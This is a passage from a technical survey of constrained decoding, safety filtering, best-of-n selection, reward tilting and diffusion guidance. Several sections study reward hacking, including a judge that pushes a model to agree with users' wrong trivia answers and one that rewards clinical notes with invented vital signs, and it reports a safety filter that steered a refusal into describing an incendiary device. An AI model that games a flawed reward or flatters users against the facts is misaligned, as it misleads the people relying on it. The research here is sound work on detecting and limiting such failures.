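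Parys and colleagues illustrate this with sums of the digits 0 and 1, such as 1+0+1. Suppose the model writes `0++`, which is invalid. Adaptive rejection sampling, the older method that CARS improves on, records only that beginning, which removes 0.09 of the probability from future draws in their example. CARS also records the other invalid continuations at each step. For instance, a sum can't begin with a plus sign or a 2, and a digit can't directly follow the first 0. Together these entries remove about 0.64.

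The main theorem about CARS states that every output it returns, including the first, follows the truncated distribution exactly, and that the chance of success never falls from one draw to the next. The trie contains only prefixes that no valid output starts with, so removing them scales up the probabilities of all valid outputs by the same factor. Step 3 then discards any remaining invalid outputs. A second theorem states that the expected amount of probability removed per draw never increases, so a developer can stop updating the trie once the gains become small.

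In tests that generated inputs for other programs, adaptive rejection sampling in some cases still rejected more than 99% of draws after 1,000 samples. CARS rejected between 70% and 95% after only 100 samples, so it needed roughly 3 to 20 draws for each valid output, compared with more than 100. For inputs in XML, a format for documents and data, CARS produced 100 valid outputs in 440 draws, while plain and adaptive rejection sampling both failed to produce 100 in 2,000 draws.

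CARS works poorly when invalid outputs don't share their beginnings. If a rule requires a particular token in twentieth place, a failed draw rules out continuations of only one of the enormous number of possible nineteen-token beginnings. With the SQLite grammar in the prompt, neither Qwen model produced 100 valid scripts in 2,000 draws by any exact method. CARS is also unnecessary when excluded outputs are rare, because plain rejection already accepts almost every draw.

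### Other repairs

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues start with a masked output and revise it with a Markov chain, a series of random changes that each depend only on the current state. At each step, the program cuts the text at a random position and writes a new ending under the mask. It accepts the new text with a probability that depends on how likely each text is under the base model and how likely the program is to propose each from the other. Every text in the chain is valid, and the distribution of the current text approaches the truncated distribution as the chain gets longer.

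In the five-bit example, a program that always restarts from the first bit accepts every move from 00000 to a string that begins with 1, but only one in sixteen of the proposed moves back. The probability of 00000 falls from 0.5 to 0.27 after one step and 0.16 after two, and it is within 0.001 of its target, 1/17, after ten. With a real grammar, nobody knows the target probabilities in advance, so it is hard to tell when to stop. This is Parys and colleagues' main objection to the method.

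Li and colleagues let the program go back and change an earlier token. In the matrix example, once the program finds that `rank` is blocked, the correct probability of starting with `matrix` falls from 60.46% to 0.55%. The program therefore keeps that token with a probability of about 0.91% and otherwise chooses a different start. On real code that used commands from an outdated library, backtracking improved accuracy by up to 39% over masking. The gains on two general programming tests were at most 8%.

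Özgü and colleagues propose SHIM, which learns to estimate h in advance. The masking software already tracks its position in the grammar and any half-written word. SHIM draws 1,000 unmasked outputs, records which are valid, and trains a small model to predict validity from this information and the next token. During generation, it multiplies each allowed token's probability by the prediction. Across 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers, the simpler full version lowered the average KL divergence from 0.165 for masking to 0.038. It took 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for a method that learns its correction while sampling. Results were less consistent for database queries, where it beat masking on three of four. The comparison also covers only valid outputs that appeared in a sample of 1,000, so it provides little evidence about rare ones.

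A developer can also train the model to suit the grammar. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) does this with reinforcement learning that rewards outputs for being likely under the original model and for preserving the information in the input. On three tasks, this raised scores by an average of 9.8 points over always taking the most likely allowed token. Because the training aims for better answers, the resulting distribution need not match the truncated one.

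Some language models, such as diffusion models, fill in many positions of a text at once, and an ordinary mask fails for them. Dang and Ermon give the example of a two-character number. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, so the mask allows a full stop in either position, but a model that fills the two positions independently can write "..". Their algorithm uses the automaton to sample all the positions jointly at each step. In a test of tool calls with random sampling, it raised Dream-7B's accuracy from 22.3% to 69.0% and added less than 5% to the running time.

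### Variety in program fuzzing

Fuzzing finds bugs by running a program on many randomly altered inputs. The seed inputs it starts from must be valid, or the program will reject them immediately, and varied, or they will all exercise the same code. A language model can write the seeds, so the quality of its sampling measurably affects the results of fuzzing.

Parys and colleagues ran a fuzzer for an hour on each set of seeds, with five trials, and counted the lines of code it reached. For a program that reads XML, seeds from masking reached about 7,115 lines, seeds from the Markov chain 7,965 and seeds from CARS 7,985. For JSON, seeds from CARS also reached about 12% more lines than seeds from masking. The small difference between CARS and the Markov chain is probably unimportant. Both did clearly better than masking, even though all three methods produced only valid seeds.

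The benefit was less clear when the same researchers generated molecules. A standard measure of chemical variety was 0.85 for CARS and 0.82 for masking, a difference well within the variation between runs.

### What a formal rule can describe

Formal rules suit unwanted outputs that a program can recognise from their characters, such as malformed JSON, calls to a forbidden tool (as in the refund example), or a listed string such as a password. But a rule covers only what its author wrote down. A ban on the refund tool does little if the assistant can also run code that pays money, and the model can still output a banned password with spaces between the letters.

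Such a rule can't exclude deception, because deception depends on more than the text. "Your parcel left yesterday" is honest if the shop's records agree and possibly a lie if they don't. Dangerous advice is hard to exclude because it can be rephrased in countless ways. A rule can block known instructions word for word, but a pattern broad enough to catch every version would also block a great deal of harmless chemistry.

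In principle the rule could be a trained classifier, since a classifier is also a program that outputs yes or no. But there is usually no practical way to tell whether an unfinished text can still be completed into one the classifier accepts, and the method would inherit the classifier's misses and false alarms.

Handwritten rules can also block good outputs. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) tested a mask that enforces type rules in the programming language TypeScript. The checker didn't support some ordinary features, such as using a function before defining it, so it blocked good programs. Qwen-2.5-32B solved 82.3% of one set of problems without the mask and 72.3% with it. When the mask blocked the usual way of writing something, the model produced unlikely code instead and sometimes ran out of time or tokens. Sanders, quoted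 by Willison, describes similar failures as "rarer but more catastrophic" because a model that goes wrong can get stuck in a loop of technically valid text.

Biagiola and colleagues varied how much of the language a syntax rule covered. A complete rule increased the share of working programs by 2.5% for a large model and by up to 54% for a small one. Incomplete rules reduced it by as much as 97%.

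### Whether format rules make answers worse

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) reported that strict formats can make models worse at reasoning, although they may help with classification by narrowing the choice of answers. Many later papers attributed these losses to the mask, but a developer who uses a mask normally also asks for the format in the prompt, and that request may affect the answer too.

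Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, measured the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of the mask. They tested six open-weight models on questions in mathematics, science and logic. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Three newer commercial models lost almost no accuracy when asked for a format, but one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, did very badly with masks for formats other than JSON, losing 59 points in mathematics with an XML mask. The models that did lose accuracy recovered most of it by answering freely first and reformatting afterwards. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) does something similar in a single pass by applying the mask only to the final answer.

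In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) argue that a mask does no harm if the prompt and the expected format stay the same. Their proof treats the model's reasoning as fixed and applies to the final answer. At each step of a valid answer, the mask divides the next token's probability by the total probability of the allowed tokens. That total is at most 1, so no valid answer becomes less likely, including the correct one. In one test, a second model extracted the answer to a word puzzle from Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning. Applying a mask during extraction raised accuracy from 60.7% to 66.1%.

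This is consistent with the distortion described earlier. Every valid string in the five-bit example keeps at least the probability it had under the unmasked model, but sixteen of them get less than truncation would give them. A mask can therefore do better than an unfiltered model but worse than rejection sampling. When Parys and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B turn questions into database queries, 52.5% of the masked queries gave the right result, compared with 57.6% for plain rejection sampling and 57.8% for CARS. CARS needed only 1.11 draws per query, so its improvement over masking took little extra sampling.

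The proof also requires the rule to permit the correct answer, but the incomplete TypeScript checker sometimes rejected correct answers. The proof counts a correct answer in the wrong format as wrong, whereas Lee and colleagues tried to recover such answers before marking them. This probably explains part of the disagreement, since a mask helps less when answers with format errors can still count as correct. The stricter marking is more realistic if a program will read the output and can't use a malformed answer. Neither result establishes what happens when the mask also covers the reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that it can then help or hurt, depending on which lines of reasoning the rule removes.

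## What happens when the score is wrong

A program can check exactly whether a reply contains sixteen digits in a row, but detecting rudeness or dangerous advice requires a learned score, which will sometimes be wrong. The same scoring error can affect a tilt and a threshold very differently.

Under a tilt, every error in the score changes an output's weight. If the score sets an output's energy 0.5 too low, the output gets 1.6 times its proper weight at β = 1 and 148 times at β = 10. Under a threshold, such an error has no effect unless it moves the output across the threshold.

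In the earlier example of four replies, disclosing a card number had an energy of 8. If the developer excludes everything above 5, a mistaken score of 6 still blocks disclosure, but a mistaken score of 4 allows it at its full base probability, 100 in a million. A tilt at β = 1 with the same mistaken score of 4 would still reduce that probability to about 2.6 in a million.

### Filtering tokens by predicted value

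*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) applies a threshold to each token during generation. A small network uses the model's internal state to predict each candidate token's value, here the probability that the finished reply will be safe. The program allows a token only if its predicted value is at least the threshold c, which truncates the distribution at each step.

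The comparison method is controlled decoding, which here uses the same predictions as a tilt, multiplying each token's probability by exp(β × value). In the earlier example, the assistant has written "Your card number", and the base model gives "ends" a probability of 0.7 and "is" 0.3. The tokens' values are 0.99 and 0.10, respectively. With c = 0.5, the filter removes "is", while a tilt with β = 2 reduces its probability to 6.7%. If the network wrongly predicts a value of 0.40 for "is", the filter still removes it, but the tilt gives it 11.6%. If the network predicts 0.55, the tilt gives it 15%, and the filter restores it to 30%.

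The rule excludes tokens with a low predicted value. If the predictions were perfect, this would exclude unsafe replies, because the value at the last token is either 0 or 1 and the filter would block any token that completed an unsafe reply. But a learned prediction can be wrong at the last token as easily as anywhere else. The program also doesn't always enforce the threshold c. It draws up to 40 candidates and takes the first that passes, but if none passes, it takes the one with the highest predicted value.

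The filter can even make a safe reply unsafe. When a user asked about making Molotov cocktails, the base model declined. With the filter, the model began with the same refusal, generated a different word partway through, and went on to describe what the device contains.

### How far an error can move each method

Einbinder and colleagues prove a worst-case bound for each method at a single token. Let η be the largest error in any token's predicted value. For the tilt, the total variation distance between the distribution with correct values and the one with wrong values is at most

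tanh(βη/2),

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, rises from 0 towards 1. With η = 0.1, the limit is 0.10 at β = 2 and 0.46 at β = 10.

For the filter, only tokens within η of the threshold matter. Let a be the base probability of the tokens whose true value is between c and c + η, which an error could wrongly block. Let b be the base probability of those between c − η and c, which an error could wrongly admit. If Z is the total probability of the tokens that should pass, the worst-case distance is the larger of

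a/Z and b/(Z − a + b).

With Z = 0.8, a = 0.02 and b = 0.03, the distance is 0.037. With Z = 0.6 and both a and b at 0.3, it is 0.5. If no token lies within η of the threshold, errors have no effect. But if every token that should pass lies just above the threshold, the distance can reach 1, while the tilt's limit is always below 1.

These bounds measure how far errors push each method from its ideal version, so they don't show which method produces fewer unsafe replies. A third result compares the methods' safety directly, for a simple case where errors push every value towards c. In a simulation with 50 tokens and errors of 0.05, the filter's average true value was 0.24 higher than the tilt's when the values formed two separate clusters, but only 0.04 higher when they bunched near the threshold.

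### Interfering with safe replies

A reply can look risky halfway through and still end safely. The filter interferes with it unnecessarily if its value ever drops below c. Let v be the probability, before the first token, that the reply to some prompt will be safe. If the values are exact, the share of safe replies that the filter disturbs is at most

c/(1 − c) × (1 − v)/v.

If v = 0.9, the odds of an unsafe reply start at 1 to 9. For the value to fall to 0.5, those odds have to reach 1 to 1, a ninefold rise. Among replies that turn out safe, the odds are a martingale, meaning that the expected next odds always equal the current odds. Ville's inequality therefore limits the chance that they ever rise ninefold to one in nine. So with c = 0.5, the filter disturbs at most 11% of safe replies to this prompt. If v = 0.5, the same threshold gives a limit of 100%, so it is not useful there.

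The proof fails for learned values, so Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold from data. They collect safe replies from the base model, record the lowest predicted value along each one, and choose c so that only a share α of these lowest values falls below it. This controls the average rate of unnecessary interference for any value network, provided future safe replies resemble the collected ones. It doesn't control how many unsafe replies get through. With a poor network, c ends up low and the filter rarely intervenes.

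The tests suggest that the filter needs a fairly high α to protect against harmful replies. On prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations about helpfulness and harm, 84% of the base model's replies were harmless. With the filter at α = 0.05, the share was 83%, which is no measurable improvement. It rose to 89.5% at α = 0.25 and 93.5% at α = 0.45, but α = 0.45 allows the filter to disturb almost half of all safe replies.

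### The comparison with controlled decoding

In their main test of robustness, Einbinder and colleagues added random noise to the predicted values. The table gives the share of harmless replies without added noise and at the highest noise level, which was twice the spread of the predictions.

| Prompts | Base model | Filter | Controlled decoding | Filter, most noise | Controlled decoding, most noise | α for the filter |
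|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 0.84 | 0.935 | 0.905 | 0.945 | 0.890 | 0.45 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.76 | 0.935 | 0.795 | 0.875 | 0.795 | 0.85 |
| BeaverTails | 0.86 | 0.925 | 0.885 | 0.895 | 0.870 | 0.65 |

The filter did better in 14 of 15 comparisons, counting those at three intermediate noise levels. The exception was on BeaverTails, where it scored 0.890 against 0.900 when the noise equaled the predictions' spread. Each figure has a standard error of about two percentage points, so without noise, only the difference on PKU-SafeRLHF is clearly larger than chance would explain.

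That difference also comes from the most favourable settings. The filter ran with α = 0.85, a level the paper advises against because it preserves so little of the base model's behaviour. Controlled decoding ran at β = 0.2, the weakest of the five strengths used elsewhere in the paper, which changes no token's weight by more than a factor of 1.22. The researchers chose these settings so that both methods met roughly the same requirement on predicted value, which is a reasonable way to match them but not the only one.

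Errors also have little effect on a tilt that weak. By the tanh bound, an error of 0.5 in the values changes the tilt by at most 0.05 at each token. On PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails, noise degraded the filter more than it degraded controlled decoding, though the filter stayed ahead. The results therefore support the claim that the filter was safer at these settings more strongly than the claim that it was more robust.

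The models were small, with at most about eight billion parameters. The judge, Llama-3.1-8B, both labelled the replies used to train the value network and graded the final results, so its consistent mistakes would not show up in the scores. It agreed with the researchers on 256 of the 280 replies they checked. The 8.6% disagreement rate is larger than the gaps on HH-RLHF and BeaverTails.

The filter's clearer advantage is that it changes less. It left some of the base model's replies unchanged, while the other steering methods altered every one.

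### Best-of-n with a faulty scorer

Best-of-n sampling is especially exposed to outputs that the scorer overrates. Suppose the scorer wrongly ranks one bad output above everything else. The program returns that output whenever it appears among the n draws. If its base probability is p, its new probability is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 0.0001, this is about 1% with 100 draws, 9.5% with 1,000 and 63% with 10,000. Extra draws make an unwanted reply more common here, whereas they made it rarer with a correct scorer.

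A threshold on the same faulty score does much less damage if it is lenient. A filter that accepts a share s of outputs raises the probability of a bad output that it wrongly accepts from p to p/s. If that probability starts at 100 in a million, discarding 1% of outputs raises it to 101 in a million, while keeping only the top 1% raises it to 10,000 in a million, or 1%, as with best-of-100.

The same reasoning applies to a tilt with a non-negative energy. Its weights never exceed 1, so however wrong the score is, no output can become more than 1/Z times as likely as it was. In the example of four replies, Z was 0.715 at β = 1, so a mistake could raise an output's probability by at most 40%. If the score penalises only rare outputs, Z is close to 1 and a mistake leaves a bad output about as common as it was. Only a method that discards most of the base distribution to get high scores can make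 a bad output many times more likely.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had Llama-3.2-3B write up to 512 answers to each problem in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and used a reward model to pick one. As the number of answers grew, accuracy rose to 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at 512. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. With more answers to choose from, the reward model increasingly picked unusual ones that it had overrated.

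### Softening and hedging the selection

One remedy is to stop before accuracy starts to fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that under fairly general conditions the average true reward has at most one turning point as n grows, so a program can look for a single best setting. The paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, uses a sample of outputs with both the scorer's rating and the true reward to find the n, or the tilt strength in soft best-of-n, at which the average true reward peaks.

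One artificial test used 60,000 replies to a single prompt and a scorer that was correct except in its top 5%, where higher scores meant lower true reward. With about 50 or more draws, soft best-of-n with a tuned β earned roughly 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. A second test used small reward models trained on preferences with a quarter of the labels wrong. With some of these models, the true reward from best-of-n peaked and then fell as the number of draws grew, and tuning β avoided the fall. Other models' scores conflicted with the true reward from the start, and for those the best β was zero.

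Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which generates a random number of replies and returns the one with the highest score. If the scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence exceeds that of an exact tilt with the same average score by at most 0.007 nats. It is therefore a convenient way to approximate a tilt, but like a tilt, it favors replies that a faulty score rates too highly.

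Aminian and colleagues' theory gives one reason why softening helps. Their upper bound on the loss from ordinary best-of-n depends on the scorer's largest error on any output, however rare. For soft best-of-n, the bound depends on an average of squared errors that weights large errors more heavily as β grows. If a scorer is completely wrong about one output in 10,000 and right about the rest, the largest squared error is 1, but at β = 4 the weighted average is about 0.0013. Softening also adds a term to the bound that shrinks as β increases, so if the scorer makes no errors, the bound is smaller for ordinary best-of-n.

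Their experiment fits this. A billion-parameter model answered prompts designed to draw harmful replies, and a separate language model judged the replies. With a weak reward model, the replies chosen by ordinary best-of-n became less harmless at large n, and softening the selection reduced this decline.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, are less convinced that best-of-n needs replacing. They measure the win rate, or how often a judge would prefer the selected reply to one from the base model. If the scorer usually orders pairs of typical replies correctly, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal by this measure. It still gets worse if n is too large, so they also give a variant whose guarantee does not weaken as n increases. Much of the benefit of hedging may therefore come from choosing n well. However, a win rate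 counts a slightly worse reply and a disastrous one as equal losses, so it is a poor guide to removing severe outputs.

Yu and colleagues change the score instead. They train a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. The copy is less accurate on unusual answers, and they subtract a multiple of its error from the score. The table shows percentage accuracy when selecting from 512 answers.

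| Test | Reward only | Reward minus penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The last column shows the results of ignoring the reward and picking the answer that looks most ordinary. This method beat the combined score on two of the three tests and came close on the third, so most of the improvement probably comes from relying less on a poor reward model. The penalty also can't detect a bad output that looks ordinary.

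### Errors without limit

Khalaf and colleagues and Aminian and colleagues assume that rewards stay between fixed limits. Many reward models have no upper limit, and Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty may then offer no protection. They treat the measured reward as the sum of a true benefit and an error. Whether the penalty protects depends on the error's tail, meaning how quickly the probability of an error falls as the error gets larger. It falls at least exponentially in a light-tailed distribution, such as a bell curve, and more slowly than any exponential in a heavy-tailed one.

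Suppose that errors give the base model's outputs a measured reward above t with probability 1/t³. One output in 10²⁷ then scores above a billion. Now take a new model that produces such outputs once in a million replies and otherwise behaves like the base model. Its average measured reward is higher by at least 1,000, yet

KL(q‖p) ≈ 0.000001 × ln(10²¹) ≈ 0.00005 nats.

With a bell curve of standard deviation 1, the same divergence could raise the average by only about 0.01. With higher thresholds and rarer outputs, the measured reward can rise by any amount at any KL divergence above zero. If the true benefit is light-tailed, its average hardly changes, because nearly all replies are what the base model would have written. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. When the score is this heavy-tailed,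 the exact tilt doesn't exist, because its normalizing constant Z is infinite for every positive β.

Hard conditioning on a high reward also fails. If a developer keeps only outputs whose measured reward exceeds a threshold, their average benefit returns to the base model's average as the threshold rises, because an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error. The proof assumes that benefit and error are independent and that the benefit's tail is sufficiently lighter than the error's.

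The result is much better with light tails. If benefit and error are independent and both light-tailed, and the benefit has no upper limit, the benefit under the best tilt grows without limit as β increases. Conditioning on a high reward also works if the error's tail falls faster than any exponential.

Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues give an example of what can happen without it. The benefit follows a standard bell curve. The error has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 2 when the benefit is between −1 and 1, and is exactly zero otherwise. Both are light-tailed and the score is correct on average. But a total of 10 is far more likely to come from a mediocre output with an error of about 9 or 10 than from an output with a true benefit of 10. As the threshold rises, the average benefit therefore approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (The paper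 gives the limit as zero, but among the mediocre outputs, those with a benefit close to 1 need a smaller error to pass and so come to dominate.)

The researchers also measured the tails of the reward distributions for two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the seven-billion-parameter Starling. The smaller model's rewards for random tokens roughly followed a bell curve, as did Starling's rewards for text written by a chat model. Starling's results for random tokens were ambiguous. A search for token sequences with unusually high rewards found none extreme enough to exploit. Using the best one in 1% of replies would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. These results are encouraging, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and a light-tailed reward suggests but does not prove that the errors are light-tailed.

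Even with heavy tails, training might not find the harmful solution, since many other models also score highly. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the divergence both keep growing. Heavy tails also don't seem to explain the reward hacking people already observe. The researchers suspect that the errors and the benefit are not independent in those cases.

A bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart. A non-negative energy meets this condition because the corresponding reward can't rise above zero. The risk returns if a developer adds an unbounded reward for helpfulness to the penalty. Clipping that reward can cause other problems. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading program, which would have no incentive to pursue gains or avoid losses beyond the clipping point.

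### Finding the mistakes before training

Even with a bounded reward, a tilt can make a rare mistake common. Dandapanthula and colleagues had a language model answer trivia questions after the user said they believed a wrong answer. The model could give either the correct answer or the user's, and it gave the user's 3.1% of the time. But the judge scored agreement with the user higher, so tilting towards the judge's score at β = 4 raised the error rate to 37.7%.

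People can label some outputs and use the labels to correct the judge before training. If those outputs come from the base model, about 97% of them are correct answers, so the labels give little information about how the judge scores wrong ones. With 256 such labels, the error rate after the tilt was still above 33%.

To choose which outputs to label, envelope sampling instead starts from the distribution that training against the uncorrected judge would produce, then gives extra weight to its rarer outputs. The resulting mixture covers the models that training might plausibly produce once the judge is corrected. In the trivia test, half of the mixture's draws were wrong answers, and 256 labels reduced the error rate to 2.1%, below the original model's. Labelling all 116 possible answers took about 450 envelope draws, compared with more than 14,000 from the base model.

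A theorem for a simplified case gives a similar ratio. Suppose there is one good output and K bad ones that the judge overrates, with a total base probability of ε, and that each label corrects the judge only on the output labeled. Any method of choosing outputs to label then needs at least on the order of K ln K labels. Envelope sampling needs only that many, while sampling from the base model needs about 1/ε times as many.

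In a more realistic test, a model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded completeness, so it also rewarded notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had mentioned. The researchers used eight labelled notes to rewrite the judge's instructions, then trained the model against the revised judge. When the eight notes came from the base model, 19.8% of the trained model's notes contained at least three invented vital signs. When they came from envelope sampling, 1.0% did, compared with 1.6% before any training.

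The labels in that test came from a stronger language model, not from doctors. The theory also assumes that the true reward is reasonably close to the judge's score, and Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that a developer usually can't verify this. The method can find only mistakes that training against the current judge would make more common, or at least leave common enough to be sampled. An output that the judge scores far too low may never come up for labelling.

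## Guidance strength, sample quality and diversity

A strong tilt can do harm even when the score is correct, because it favours the best-scoring outputs over other acceptable ones. This is clearest in image generators, most of which use guidance, in which a single number, the guidance scale, sets how strongly the model pushes a picture towards the prompt.

### How guidance works

The network in a diffusion model is a denoiser. Given a noisy image x, it estimates the average of all the clean images that could have become x when noise was added, and the sampler moves x part of the way towards that estimate. D(x) is the estimate without a prompt, and D(x | c) is the estimate with a prompt or class c.

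Classifier guidance, which dates from 2021, needs a second network that estimates p(c | x), the probability that a noisy image belongs to class c. At every step the sampler adds a push in the direction that raises ln p(c | x) fastest, multiplied by the guidance scale γ. Classifier-free guidance followed in 2022 and does without the second network. It runs the denoiser with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference:

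guided estimate = D(x) + γ × (D(x | c) − D(x)).

At γ = 0 the prompt has no effect, and γ = 1 gives the ordinary conditional model. Developers usually choose larger values because unguided images tend to look poor.

Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, give the target density as proportional to p(x) p(c | x)^γ for classifier guidance and to p(x | c)^γ p(x)^(1−γ) for classifier-free guidance. These are the same density, since p(x | c) is proportional to p(x) p(c | x) by Bayes' rule. It is a tilt of the unprompted model with energy −ln p(c | x) and tilt strength γ.

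Suppose two pictures are equally likely without a prompt, and a classifier gives the first a 90% probability of showing a dog and the second 50%. The ordinary conditional model produces the first 1.8 times as often as the second. At a guidance strength of γ = 5, the ratio is 1.8⁵, or about 19. The second picture may be a good photograph of a dog seen from behind, but the tilt makes it rare because it is less typical.

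### Moving the mean or narrowing the spread

How much variety a tilt removes depends on the shape of its energy. Suppose the base distribution is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Tilting it with a linear reward, r(x) = x, multiplies its density by exp(βx). Since −x²/2 + βx = −(x − β)²/2 + β²/2, the result is a normal distribution with mean β, and its standard deviation stays at 1 however strong the tilt.

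The quadratic energy E(x) = (x − 2)²/2 penalises distance from 2. The tilted distribution is a normal distribution with mean 2β/(1 + β) and variance 1/(1 + β), so at β = 3 its mean is 1.5 and its standard deviation is 0.5. With the linear reward, the tilted distribution has the same mean at β = 1.5, but its standard deviation stays at 1 and its KL divergence from the base distribution is lower (1.1 nats instead of 1.4).

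In theory, diffusion models can apply both linear and quadratic reward tilts exactly. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (Karczewski, Blohm and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula in which the tilted denoiser is the original denoiser with altered inputs. A linear reward shifts the noisy image, and a quadratic reward also lowers the noise level passed to the network. Neither tilt needs extra computation.

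The effect of guidance on diversity depends on how much pictures that match the prompt vary compared with pictures in general. Suppose both groups follow bell curves. If they vary equally, ln p(x | c) − ln p(x) is linear in x, and guidance only moves the mean. If matching pictures vary less, the difference is quadratic, and guidance narrows the spread.

### Why guidance misses its target

*Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance* (Moufad, Ghorbel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem using a single number, x, instead of an image. The number x follows a standard normal distribution, and the "prompt" is a reading of x with a random error. If the error has variance 1 and the reading is 2, the target of guidance is the quadratic tilt above, with β = γ.

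Sampling from that tilted distribution requires a denoiser for tilted images with noise added. Guidance instead tilts densities that are already noisy, which gives a different result. At γ = 3 the tilted distribution has variance 0.25, so adding noise of variance 1 should give 1.25, but the guided estimate corresponds to a variance of 1. Moufad and colleagues prove that choosing another target distribution would not fix this, because no distribution of clean images produces the variances that guidance implies across all noise levels.

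Solving the equations for a deterministic sampler, which adds no fresh noise after the start, gives the final distribution in this example.

| Guidance scale | Mean, exact tilt | Spread, exact tilt | Mean, guidance | Spread, guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 0.41 | 2.33 | 0.18 |

The exact tilt never goes past 2, the value in the prompt, but guidance overshoots it at the largest scale. The spread also shrinks much faster under guidance than under the exact tilt. A similar effect may explain the garish colours of strongly guided images, whose pixel values tend to reach their limits.

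Moufad and colleagues also identify what is missing. The correct direction at each step is the guided direction plus (γ − 1) times the gradient of

R(x) = (1/(γ − 1)) × ln Σ p(x₀ | x, c)^γ p(x₀ | x)^(1−γ),

where the sum runs over the clean images x₀ that could lie behind x. This is a Rényi divergence, a relative of KL divergence that is likewise zero when two distributions agree. It is large where the prompt still makes a big difference to the finished picture. The missing term pushes the noisy image towards such places, so it acts as a repulsive force against the pull of the most typical pictures. In a simulation with 1,000 samples, guidance sent the samples to a single peak of a distribution that had others, and the extra term prevented this.

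The term is hard to compute, but it shrinks in proportion to the variance of the noise, so guidance is wrong mainly in the early steps and nearly right in the last ones. The paper's sampler therefore makes a first image with little or no guidance, then repeatedly adds a small amount of noise and removes it under strong guidance. In tests on image and text-to-audio generation, this method beat ordinary guidance on every measure the researchers used.

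Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derive the exact density that deterministic guidance produces. It is the intended tilt multiplied by

exp(−½ γ(γ − 1) × A(x)),

where A(x) adds up the squared disagreement between the prompted and unprompted directions along the whole path from noise to image. An image loses probability if its path crosses regions where the two disagree strongly. If they disagree equally everywhere, the factor cancels when the density is rescaled and guidance hits its target, as it does in the linear case. With a constant scale, the noisiest steps carry far more weight than the rest, so Jiang and Ma propose a schedule that evens this out.

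### Several kinds of picture for one prompt

A single bell curve doesn't capture the several distinct kinds of picture that a prompt usually allows. Pfrommer and colleagues solve a case in which the pictures for a prompt form several bell-shaped clusters, all the same shape and equally far from a common centre. Pictures without a prompt form one cluster of that shape at the centre. They chose a single cluster because real models produce visibly worse images without a prompt, as if they had learned a coarser distribution.

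The guided density is then a product of two factors. The first moves each cluster γ times as far from the centre and multiplies its variance by γ, which exaggerates whatever sets that kind of picture apart. The second is a weight proportional to

exp(−((γ − 1)/(2γ)) × ‖z‖²),

where z is the starting noise that would lead to x if that noise came from a bell curve γ times as wide in variance as the clusters, and ‖z‖ is its length in units of the clusters' spread. The weight is greatest for the picture that grows from zero noise, so samples gather around it.

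A one-dimensional example has two equally likely clusters, centred at −3 and 3, each with a spread of 1. At γ = 10 the centres move to −30 and 30, but half of the samples on the right are pulled back towards the middle and land below about 27.

The gathering has a limit. The coefficient (γ − 1)/(2γ) never exceeds 1/2, and Pfrommer and colleagues prove that the weight never becomes narrower than the original clusters. Their result differs from the table above, where the spread keeps shrinking as γ grows, because they assume that prompted and unprompted clusters have the same spread. Under that assumption, a single cluster behaves like the linear case. They call the assumption unrealistic, so the limit may not hold for real models in general.

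The experiments show partial collapse. Starting a real model from exactly zero noise often produced badly distorted images, so the experiments used random noise without its coarse patterns instead. They tested prompts whose pictures split almost evenly between two variants, such as an animal facing left or right, and tracked 512 starting noises as the guidance scale rose. In the image model FLUX-Klein-9B, the variant in the picture made from this substitute noise became more common, as predicted, but the other variant still appeared in some pictures even at high scales.

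### What the measurements show

Researchers have known about the trade-off between quality and diversity since guidance was introduced. FID, a common measure, compares the features of a whole set of generated images with those of real ones, so it worsens when variety is lost. Pfrommer and colleagues note that in the original papers FID was best at small guidance scales, while Inception Score, which depends more on the quality of individual images, kept improving as the scale rose.

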